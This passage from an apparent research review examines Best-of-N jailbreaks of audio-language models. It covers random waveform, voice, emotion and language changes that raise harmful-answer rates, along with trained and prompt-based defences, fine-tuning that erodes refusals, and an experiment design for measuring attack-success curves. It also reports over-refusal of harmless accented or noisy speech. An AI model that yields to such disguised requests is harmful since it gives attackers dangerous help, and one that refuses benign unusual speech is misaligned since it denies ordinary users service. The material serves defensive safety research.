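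The number of search steps can't replace a success curve either. Successful attacks on the larger model took an average of 19 steps after adversarial training and 17 after ordinary refusal training. These averages differ little and exclude failed attacks. For most models the attack stopped improving at around 100 steps, but that is the limit of a search from one starting point, whereas a Best-of-N attacker draws a new random alteration on each attempt.

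### Random changes against a prompt and a guard

Feng and colleagues gave the attacker 20 recordings of each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, the original and 19 altered versions. They ran two separate attacks. The first changed the waveform, choosing at random among fixed settings for properties such as speed, pitch, volume, noise, echo and compression. The second generated the request afresh with a different voice, accent, emotion, speaking rate or language. These are the averages for the ten models:

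| Defence | Plain speech | Best of 20, waveform changes | Best of 20, changes of voice or language | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| Input guard | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The guard is a separate classifier, built on Whisper, that blocks recordings before they reach the model. The defensive prompt is a written instruction to answer harmless requests normally and refuse practical help with harmful ones. Neither defence trains the model itself. Both require less work than augmentation-based safety training, which would have to perform better to justify the extra effort, but their results do not show whether it would.

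The guard worked well when the attacker read out a conventional jailbreak prompt, cutting the attack success rate from 17.6% to 0.4%. It was a poor trade-off against waveform changes, lowering the success rate by 3.4 percentage points but raising refusals of benign requests by 13.6 points.

The defensive prompt did much better against both attacks, but also made the models refuse far more harmless requests. General reluctance to answer explains only part of the prompt's protection, because the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell by about a third, from 82.9% to 53.9%, while the success rate of waveform changes fell tenfold. Many of these models can evidently refuse an altered harmful request when instructed to, which is a hopeful sign that training could make such refusals the default.

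The prompt also increased refusals of harmless requests by widely varying amounts. Voxtral Small's refusal rate on these requests rose from 1% to 51%. The rate for MiDashengLM, another open model, rose from 5% to 14%, while the success rate of waveform changes fell from 37% to 7%. On MOSS-Audio-4B, the prompt raised the success rate of the voice and language attack from 12% to 22%.

The waveform changes were milder than those of Hughes and colleagues. Speed ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the original, pitch shifted by up to about three semitones either way, and the recordings had no background speech or music. The researchers also replaced any recording that Whisper could not transcribe well. Even so, trying 20 versions of each request tripled the average success rate. The models used greedy decoding, so this increase came almost entirely from the alterations.

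Results varied widely around that average. The waveform attack succeeded on 62% of requests for Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, but on 6% or fewer for four of the ten models. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain requests and only one of the 100 when the attacker had 20 versions of each. Some open models can therefore already withstand a short, mild attack, though the reason is not clear from this comparison.

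### Voices, emotions and languages

The usual augmentations do not include the more successful of the two attacks. Training on changes in speed, pitch, volume and background sound would not add new accents, emotions or languages, so an attacker could switch to those.

It is hard to tell how much of the 45.8% comes from the voice, because only 283 of the attack's 2,000 recordings were in English. The rest were machine translations into nine other languages, so the attack changed the words as well as the sound. The models may refuse less reliably in Korean or Russian, in which case typed requests in those languages would expose the same weakness.

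Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, avoided this problem by varying only the delivery of each request. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests in a neutral voice, 32 in a fast one, 35 in an angry one and 38 in a panicked one. An attacker who could choose among six deliveries succeeded on 44 requests with Qwen2-Audio and on 15 with GPT-4o.

On Qwen2-Audio, different deliveries often succeeded on the same requests. If their successes had been independent, the neutral, fast, angry and panicked voices alone would have succeeded on about 72 requests, but all six deliveries together succeeded on only 44. Several deliveries seem to exploit the same broad weakness. On the Gemini models, by contrast, no combination of Best-of-N's augmentations worked on more than 4% of requests. A broad weakness should be easier to train away, because even a small number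 of panicked recordings would include many that the model fails to refuse.

An earlier benchmark, *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), found evidence to the contrary. It tested seven kinds of edit, including changes of speed and emotion, with one attempt per recording. Several edits made SALMONN, an older open model, much more likely to give harmful answers, but most had no such effect on Qwen2-Audio. The results may differ from Qian and Li's because each of their deliveries changes several properties of the voice together, so their "fast" voice differs in more than speed. The two studies also used different requests and speech software.

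Modern text-to-speech software makes it fairly easy to add emotional and accented speech to the training set. Covering other languages takes more work, because someone also has to translate the requests and check the refusals.

### Trained defences from 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues describe defences for audio-language models as limited and reactive compared with the attacks. The trained defences introduced since 2025 reduce harmful answers, sometimes dramatically. However, their published tests do not include Best-of-N jailbreaking, and none appears to have used its random augmentations in training.

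*AEGIS* leaves the original model frozen and trains two small additions. A gate reads the activations in a middle layer and gives the request a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, adapters in later layers push the activations towards a refusal:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,g\,BAh$$

Here $h$ is a layer's activations, $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The software raises $\alpha$ until the model starts to refuse.

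Training reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% across six models and three collections of audio jailbreaks. When the training left out the collection used for testing, the average was 2.6%. The difference was much larger for some models. On Voxtral Small, unsafe answers to two of the collections fell from 18.9% and 22.8% to 0.6% each when training included similar jailbreaks, but only to 10.3% and 13.2% when it didn't. Augmentation-based safety training can therefore almost eliminate failures on the kinds of recording it includes while reducing failures on other kinds by less than half.

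The paper calls the increase in refusals of benign requests marginal. The increase averaged 6.3 percentage points, but the refusal rate more than tripled for Voxtral Small, from 3.2% to 10.9%, and nearly doubled for Gemma 4, from 10.8% to 21.2%.

The researchers also compared AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio, using the version that had not trained on the collection being tested. One rival was the representation training of Yang, Qu and colleagues, which had kept benign refusals very low in its own tests on plain speech. Another was *SARSteer* (2025), which pushes the model's activations towards refusal without any training. A third simply transcribed the recording first and gave the model the text. The table gives the share of unsafe answers and the change in benign refusals in percentage points:

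| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | |
| Representation training | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| *SARSteer* | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| Transcribing first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| *AEGIS* | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

Representation training hardly helped, and on JALMBench it made the model less safe. The AEGIS team retrained it on their own data, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the original may work better than this score suggests. The result still suggests that a method's success on plain speech poorly predicts its success on disguised requests. Transcribing requests first did surprisingly badly on JALMBench, which suggests that removing the sound is not enough when the wording is also part of the attack.

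All these tests use fixed sets of recordings, so they measure an average failure rate, not how attack success grows with repeated attempts. If every request had even a 0.4% chance of failure on each random augmentation, 1,000 attempts per request would break 98% of requests.

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) trained a guard rather than the model itself. One part of the guard transcribes the recording with Whisper and passes the text to a classifier. To prepare the classifier for transcription errors, they converted its training text to speech and back. This raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of recordings and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another.

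This is among the closest published measurements of how much a safety system gains from training on varied versions of the same request. The errors fell by a little over a third. If a defence cut every request's $p$ by that much, an attacker would need only about one and a half times as many attempts. Adding background sounds to one set of recordings also still lowered the complete guard's accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3%.

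Developers of commercial models have described the problem, but in too little detail to settle the question. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o says the company trained the model on diverse voices so that it would behave the same way for different speakers. The card also mentions anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise and echo made the model's safety behaviour less robust, and says remedies were still in development. Hughes and colleagues published their attack a few months later. OpenAI or its competitors may since have trained models on altered harmful speech without publishing the results.

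### How harmless fine-tuning can undo refusals

Refusals learned from altered recordings must also persist through later training. Companies often adapt open models to their own recordings, which can weaken refusals even when every recording is harmless. Roh and colleagues found that training on randomly chosen recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.2% to between 5% and 12% on Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 7.7% to between 14% and 25% on Audio Flamingo 3, depending on the number of recordings. With specially selected recordings, the rate reached 87.1% in the worst case.

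The most damaging recordings differed from model to model. For Kimi-Audio, they were the ones closest in meaning to harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-Omni, harmless recordings chosen because they sounded like harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers to 23%, but recordings chosen the same way lowered it to 3% on Audio Flamingo 3. One text-to-speech program read all the harmful requests, so sounding like a harmful request may partly have meant sounding like that program.

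The encoder stayed frozen, so the change must have happened in later parts of the model. Roh and colleagues traced it to the last third of the language model, where the internal signal for refusal collapsed, although earlier layers still seemed to represent harmful requests as harmful. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they calculated this signal by comparing 519 refused requests with the only one the original model answered, so the result for that model is fragile.

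*AEGIS* describes a similar gap in models that nobody had fine-tuned this way. When a jailbreak succeeded, a simple classifier could still distinguish it from a harmless request using the model's middle layers, yet the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. If this also holds for randomly altered requests, training would only have to make the model act on what it already recognises, rather than teach it to recognise a harmful request in every possible sound. That would favour a ceiling over a shift. However, the classifier may have relied partly on other differences between the harmful and harmless recordings, such as length or wording.

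Roh and colleagues tested two remedies. Fine-tuning on the harmless recordings that least resembled harmful ones kept Audio Flamingo 3 safe and mostly worked for Kimi-Audio. It failed for Qwen2.5-Omni, perhaps because that model started with so few failures that almost any further training would disturb it. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt brought harmful answers close to zero for all three models on one of their two test sets.

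The obvious way to make a model more useful in noisy places is to fine-tune it on harmless speech with noise or unfamiliar accents. These results suggest that doing so without also including refusals could make the model less safe. Roh and colleagues tested only plain harmful speech, so the effect on refusals of altered recordings is unknown.

### Who bears the cost of refusing unusual audio

A model that refuses unusual recordings will mostly refuse people who mean no harm, such as those with a strong accent, a cheap microphone or a noisy kitchen. Current studies are poorly designed to detect this. Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only on unaltered speech in the style of a middle-aged man with a neutral accent, so they would have missed a model that refuses whenever there is noise.

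The overall refusal rate on benign requests can also hide the harm. Suppose 5% of harmless recordings are noisy or strongly accented, and training raises the refusal rate for those from 10% to 60% while leaving the rest at 10%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 12.5%, even though the assistant now refuses most harmless requests from the affected users.

Trying again helps an attacker, whose attempts each sound different, more than it helps users with strong accents. If a user's accent triggers the refusal, repeating the question in the same accent will probably lead to another refusal.

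Current models seem to treat groups of speakers differently, though not always in the expected direction. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on speech that sounds harmful alone but is harmless in context, such as an alarming remark made during a sports match. The models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these recordings. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% with a male voice and 41.8% with a female one. Faster speech led to more refusals from one Gemini model and fewer from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni. The study found no consistent pattern across models, so unusual speech does not reliably get more refusals.

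Another risk is mishearing, since a model that mishears an innocent question may well refuse it. *AHELM* (2025), a comparison of 14 audio-language models, found that dedicated speech recognisers handled background noise better than the audio-language models did. It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike most of the other models, transcribed some groups of speakers significantly less accurately than others. These tests measured transcription rather than refusals.

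Preference training could add its own bias if it relies on people's ratings of speech. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected such ratings from mostly white, native English speakers in the United States, and warns that training on them could teach models to devalue other accents and dialects. The study left out harmful requests, so it did not test whether such a bias would affect refusals.

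It is harder to decide how a model should treat background sound. In AOR-Bench, the background shows why a request is harmless, and all the models refused less often when they also received a written description of it. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, however, background sound is part of the attack. Augmentation-based safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals whatever the background, which teaches the model to ignore sounds that could show a request is harmless. A model that gives those sounds more weight would refuse fewer harmless requests, but an attacker could then add the noise of a sports match to make a harmful request seem harmless.

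## How to test whether the curve has flattened

The missing experiment needs three versions of one open model: the original, one trained to refuse clean harmful speech, and one trained to refuse randomly altered harmful speech. Comparing the altered-speech version with the original would measure the total benefit of the training. Comparing it with the clean-speech version would show how much of that benefit comes from the alterations rather than from training on more refusals.

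### Training the three versions

Both trained versions should get the same harmful requests, refusals, harmless questions and number of training steps. The harmless questions need to match because Roh and colleagues found that training on harmless speech can itself weaken refusals, by an amount that depends on the recordings. However, the altered-speech version needs altered recordings of the harmless questions, or it may learn to refuse noisy speech. The clean-speech version should be trained only on clean recordings, because if harmless questions were its only noisy examples, it might learn to answer any noisy request.

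The original model should refuse most plain requests but comply with many of them within a few thousand altered attempts. Of the models that Feng and colleagues tested, Audio Flamingo 3 is so easy to break that few hard requests would remain to study, and Qwen3-Omni might yield too few successful attacks. A model between these two in robustness would be better.

Researchers should also repeat each training run with several random seeds, because two runs of the same training can give different models. The attack's results vary between runs too. When Hughes and colleagues repeated it on GPT-4o Mini with typed requests and new seeds, the rank correlations in difficulty were 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

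### Choosing the test recordings

The 159 HarmBench requests in human voices would make a good test set, as long as no version trains on them. All three versions should receive the same altered files, so that none gets an easier set by luck.

The main test would use the published attack, with σ = 0.25. Shorter tests at 0.1 and 0.5 would show whether the protection extends to milder and harsher alterations. As in training, a speech recogniser should screen out unintelligible recordings, using the same cut-off for harmful and harmless speech.

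Other tests should use alterations that were left out of training. Hughes and colleagues have two that they did not use in Best-of-N jailbreaking. One adds the echo of a small, medium or large room, using real and simulated recordings of how rooms respond to sound. The other imitates a bad telephone line by reducing the recording to 8,000 samples per second, compressing it with a telephone codec and converting it back to 16,000. Each has only a few settings, so it would work best combined with the six usual effects. Testing accents and emotional delivery, which have succeeded against some models, requires new recordings of the requests.

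Sending each version the unaltered recordings 500 times would also help. If altered recordings succeed no more often than unaltered ones on the altered-speech version, training has closed the gaps that the alterations exploit, and any remaining successes come from chance in sampling the answer.

The test set, like the training set, needs a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same alterations. Researchers can then compare the benign refusal rate with the attack success rate at each alteration strength. Graders should record replies such as "I couldn't make that out" separately from refusals, because an increase in these replies for both harmful and harmless speech means the model has become worse at recognizing speech.

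### How many calls it takes

Sending 7,200 versions of 159 requests takes up to 1,144,800 calls for each version of the model. Feng and colleagues' waveform attack used 20 recordings per request, which took an average of 33.5 seconds to prepare, plus 25 seconds to run the model and grade its answers. At that speed, one similar computer would need about 22 days to prepare the recordings once, then 17 days to run and grade each version of the model. Several computers could share the work. A shorter test of 500 attempts per request adds 79,500 calls per version.

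Stopping at the first success, as the attack does, would save calls but give a poor estimate of a request's $p$. If the request breaks on attempt $n$, the obvious estimate is $1/n$, which is too high on average because of lucky early breaks. For a request with $p = 0.001$, it averages about 0.007. Continuing until a request has, say, 20 confirmed successes gives a much better estimate and takes few attempts for an easy request.

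The calls this saves should go to the hardest requests, as in the sampling method of Kazdan and colleagues. They show that, for a simple way of estimating success at $k$ attempts, the best number of samples for a request is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

This is largest at $p = 1/(2k)$, or about 0.00007 when $k$ is 7,200. So the requests that should get the most attempts will probably never succeed during the run.

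### What a run without successes can show

Setting the chance of $n$ failures in a row to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 7,200 failures, the limit is $3/7{,}200$, or about 0.0004. The true $p$ could be just below that, far below it, or zero:

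| True p | Chance of no success in 7,200 attempts | Chance of a success within 100,000 | Within 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 5.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 93% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 99.3% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A request with $p = 0.00001$ would therefore usually look unbreakable in this experiment, although an attacker with a million attempts would almost certainly break it. If many requests were like this, the success curve would appear to have a ceiling.

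Pooling the unbroken requests gives a tighter limit on their average $p$, but only with fresh attempts. These requests were chosen because all their earlier attempts failed, so counting those failures again would make them look safer than they are. Suppose 60 requests survive the main run, and another 7,200 attempts at each also fail. With 432,000 fresh failures, the group's average $p$ is probably below 0.000007. If so, at most about 7% of these requests would break within 10,000 further attempts. For a million further attempts, this calculation gives no useful limit.

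### When the grader is wrong

A grader that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 sounds excellent. But the chance of at least one such mistake in 7,200 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{7200} \approx 51\%$$

A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore seem to have answered 51% of requests. Keeping that figure below 1% would require a grader that mistakes fewer than one in 700,000 refusals for a harmful answer. No automatic grader should be trusted to be that accurate without human review.

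Human review of flagged answers matters most when the model is safe, which is also when there are fewest to read. For a perfectly safe model, this grader would flag only about 114 answers in the whole run, which one person could read in a day. The reviewers should not know which version of the model produced an answer. Hughes and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes transcribed or captioned a recording instead of answering it, and that their grader sometimes counted this as harmful. Training could change how often that happens, and without review, that change could look like a difference in safety.

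A grader can also miss harmful answers. If it catches 65% of them, every $p$ appears to be 0.65 times its true value, which looks like a small shift. This shift cancels out when comparing versions of the model only if the grader misses the same share for each. The rule that excludes answers of 50 words or fewer would also make a model appear safer if it learned to give shorter harmful answers. Reading random refusals would turn up almost no missed answers when $p$ is small, but a second grader that flags answers more readily could pick out doubtful ones for people to read.

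### Plateaus that human review creates

Human review must happen during the run, not after it. When reviewers overruled the grader in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the request counted as a failure for the rest of the curve, even if the attack had used only a small fraction of its allotted attempts.

Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of a real success and $f$ of a false alarm, both small. Whichever comes first ends the attack, so the share of such requests that can ever count as broken is about

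$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

If both are 0.0005, the corrected curve levels off at 50%. Without false alarms, 97% of these requests would have broken within 7,200 attempts.

This mistake matters more for a well-defended model, because a low $p$ makes a larger share of the flagged answers false. Hughes and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1% for typed requests to GPT-4o, 6% for Llama 3 8B and 43% for the circuit-broken Llama. These are probably the shares of flagged answers that reviewers rejected, because a grader that flagged 43% of all refusals would have stopped nearly every attack within a few attempts. This reading also fits Llama 3 8B, since its 94% success rate after review implies 100% before it, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports that attacks on that model succeeded for every request.

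The circuit-broken model's success rate of 52% after review would then have been about 91% before it. False alarms would have ended the attack early on roughly 39% of the requests, so the true success rate after 10,000 attempts could be anywhere from 52% to 91%. This considerably weakens the evidence that circuit breaking flattened the curve. False alarms may also explain the two figures for Cygnet with the changed system prompt, since 67% after review implies about 84% before, close to the 86% in the caption.

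The audio results have the same problem on a smaller scale. False positive rates were 14% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 11% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the attack stopped too early on about 12% and 7% of requests, respectively. Hughes and colleagues suggest continuing from where the attack stopped, and a new experiment should do this whenever a reviewer rejects an answer.

### Why resampling can bend the curve

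A single run records the attempt at which each request first succeeded, but some requests succeed early partly by chance. To reduce this effect, Hughes and colleagues used bootstrapping, which simulates new runs by resampling the results of the real one. For each request, they drew at random from its recorded successes and failures until they drew a success, and then averaged 100 simulated runs.

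If a request never succeeded in the first run, the method has no success to draw and treats the request's $p$ as zero. Some of these requests would succeed in a real second run.

Drawing without replacement, as Hughes and colleagues describe, flattens the simulated curve towards the end because it moves each success to a random position among the attempts made at that request. A request that broke on attempt 5,000 may now break on attempt 800, but no unbroken request can replace it near the end. If the real breaks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the simulated curve is exactly horizontal at the last attempt, whether or not the model has a ceiling. A line fitted to a short run is then too flat, and its forecasts can be too low.

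The modified bootstrap instead gives each unbroken request a random $p$ between the smallest value estimated for a broken request and about a thirtieth of that value. Hughes and colleagues chose this range to make a short run on GPT-4o Mini match a longer one. On two robust models tested with images, the method overshot by 32 and 26 percentage points.

The range greatly overstates an attacker's likely success against a robust model. If the hardest broken request took 1,000 attempts, the range implies that about two thirds of the unbroken requests would break by attempt 7,200. That may be reasonable when only a few requests remain, but for a model that has resisted most of them, it predicts a surge that may not happen. A correction tuned on GPT-4o Mini would therefore fail for a model successfully trained on altered speech.

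### Fitting the distribution of p

It is better to fit the distribution of $p$ directly to the numbers of confirmed successes and attempts for each request. The beta-binomial method of Kazdan and colleagues does this and allows the number of attempts to vary between requests. Choosing the next request based on earlier results doesn't bias the fit, because the choice doesn't depend on the unknown parameters.

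The beta distribution has no group of requests with $p$ exactly zero, so it needs an extra parameter to represent a ceiling. Let $\pi$ be the share of unbreakable requests. The probability of $s$ successes in $n$ attempts at a request is then

$$P(s) = \pi\,[s=0] + (1-\pi)\binom{n}{s}\frac{\mathrm{B}(s+b,\;n-s+\beta)}{\mathrm{B}(b,\beta)}$$

where $[s=0]$ is 1 if there were no successes and 0 otherwise, $b$ and $\beta$ are the parameters of the beta distribution, and $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function that normalises it. Researchers would fit this once with $\pi = 0$ and once with $\pi$ free, and see whether the second fit is clearly better.

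The curve's shape often won't show whether it has flattened, because a power law with a very small $b$ can look like a ceiling. With $b = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, about 39% of requests remain unbroken after 7,200 attempts, and the curve looks almost flat even though it is still rising. More attempts can help distinguish the two explanations. Under a power law, doubling the number of attempts breaks a share $1-2^{-b}$ of the remaining requests, which is 6.7% when $b = 0.1$. Of 159 requests, about 62 would remain, and roughly four of them should break in the next 7,200 attempts. The chance that none would break is about 1.4%. This follow-up takes 446,400 calls, less than half as many as the main run, and would be well worth doing.

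Distinguishing a lower exponent from a shift may be harder. In the invented test set used earlier, a tenfold shift leaves the exponent at 0.3, while squaring every $p$ halves it to 0.15. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, about half of the remaining requests break after the shift, compared with 29% after the squaring. With 159 requests, that difference is only about two standard errors. A full fit would do somewhat better because it uses more of the data, but the result could easily be inconclusive.

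Repeating the same requests more times will not fully solve this. Feng, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated exponent falls in proportion to the number of requests. In their tests, cutting the requests from 159 to 40 raised the average forecasting error from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Adding the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and the 246 from JALMBench would bring the total to about 500, minus any duplicates. For this question, adding them is probably a better use of calls than running the original 159 much longer.

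They calculate the confidence interval for a forecast from $n$ attempts to $N$ by putting the upper and lower limits for $b$ into their forecasting rule. Suppose half the requests break within 100 attempts and $b$ is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is 87%, with an interval from 80% to 92%. That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the starting figure of 50%, which is about eight points either way with 159 requests. Researchers should resample whole requests to include it.

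### Telling the outcomes apart

The most important measure is the number of attempts the altered-speech version takes to reach a given success rate, divided by the number the clean-speech version takes to reach the same rate. This ratio doesn't depend on the power law being right.

| Outcome | Ratio of attempts as the success rate rises | Fitted distribution | Further attempts at unbroken requests |
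|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Stays about the same | Lower values of p, same b | Break at the rate the old b predicts |
| Lower exponent | Keeps growing | Clearly lower b, with π near zero | Break, but more slowly |
| Ceiling | Grows until one version can't reach the rate | Clearly better fit with π above zero | None break |
| Gain on easy requests only | Shrinks towards 1 | High values of p fall, low ones barely change | Break about as fast as before |

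In the invented test set, a tenfold shift gives a ratio of 10 at success rates of about 77% and 88%. Squaring every $p$ instead gives a ratio of about 100 at 77% and about 1,000 at 88%.

The ratio is informative only if both versions reach fairly high success rates. At first, success is nearly proportional to the number of attempts, so the ratio is constant whatever the distribution of $p$. If training is so effective that only 5% of requests succeed within 7,200 attempts, the result will look like a shift even if the curve would flatten later. Researchers would then need more attempts, or a spoken prefix that raises the success rate of both versions, though adding a prefix would mean testing a different attack.

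An apparent ceiling also applies only to the attack and the number of attempts tested. If the model still refuses the unbroken requests in the follow-up, the curve is flat up to about 14,400 attempts with those alterations. The tests with stronger effects, room echo, telephone codecs and new accents would then show whether the ceiling holds when the attacker alters the sound in other ways.
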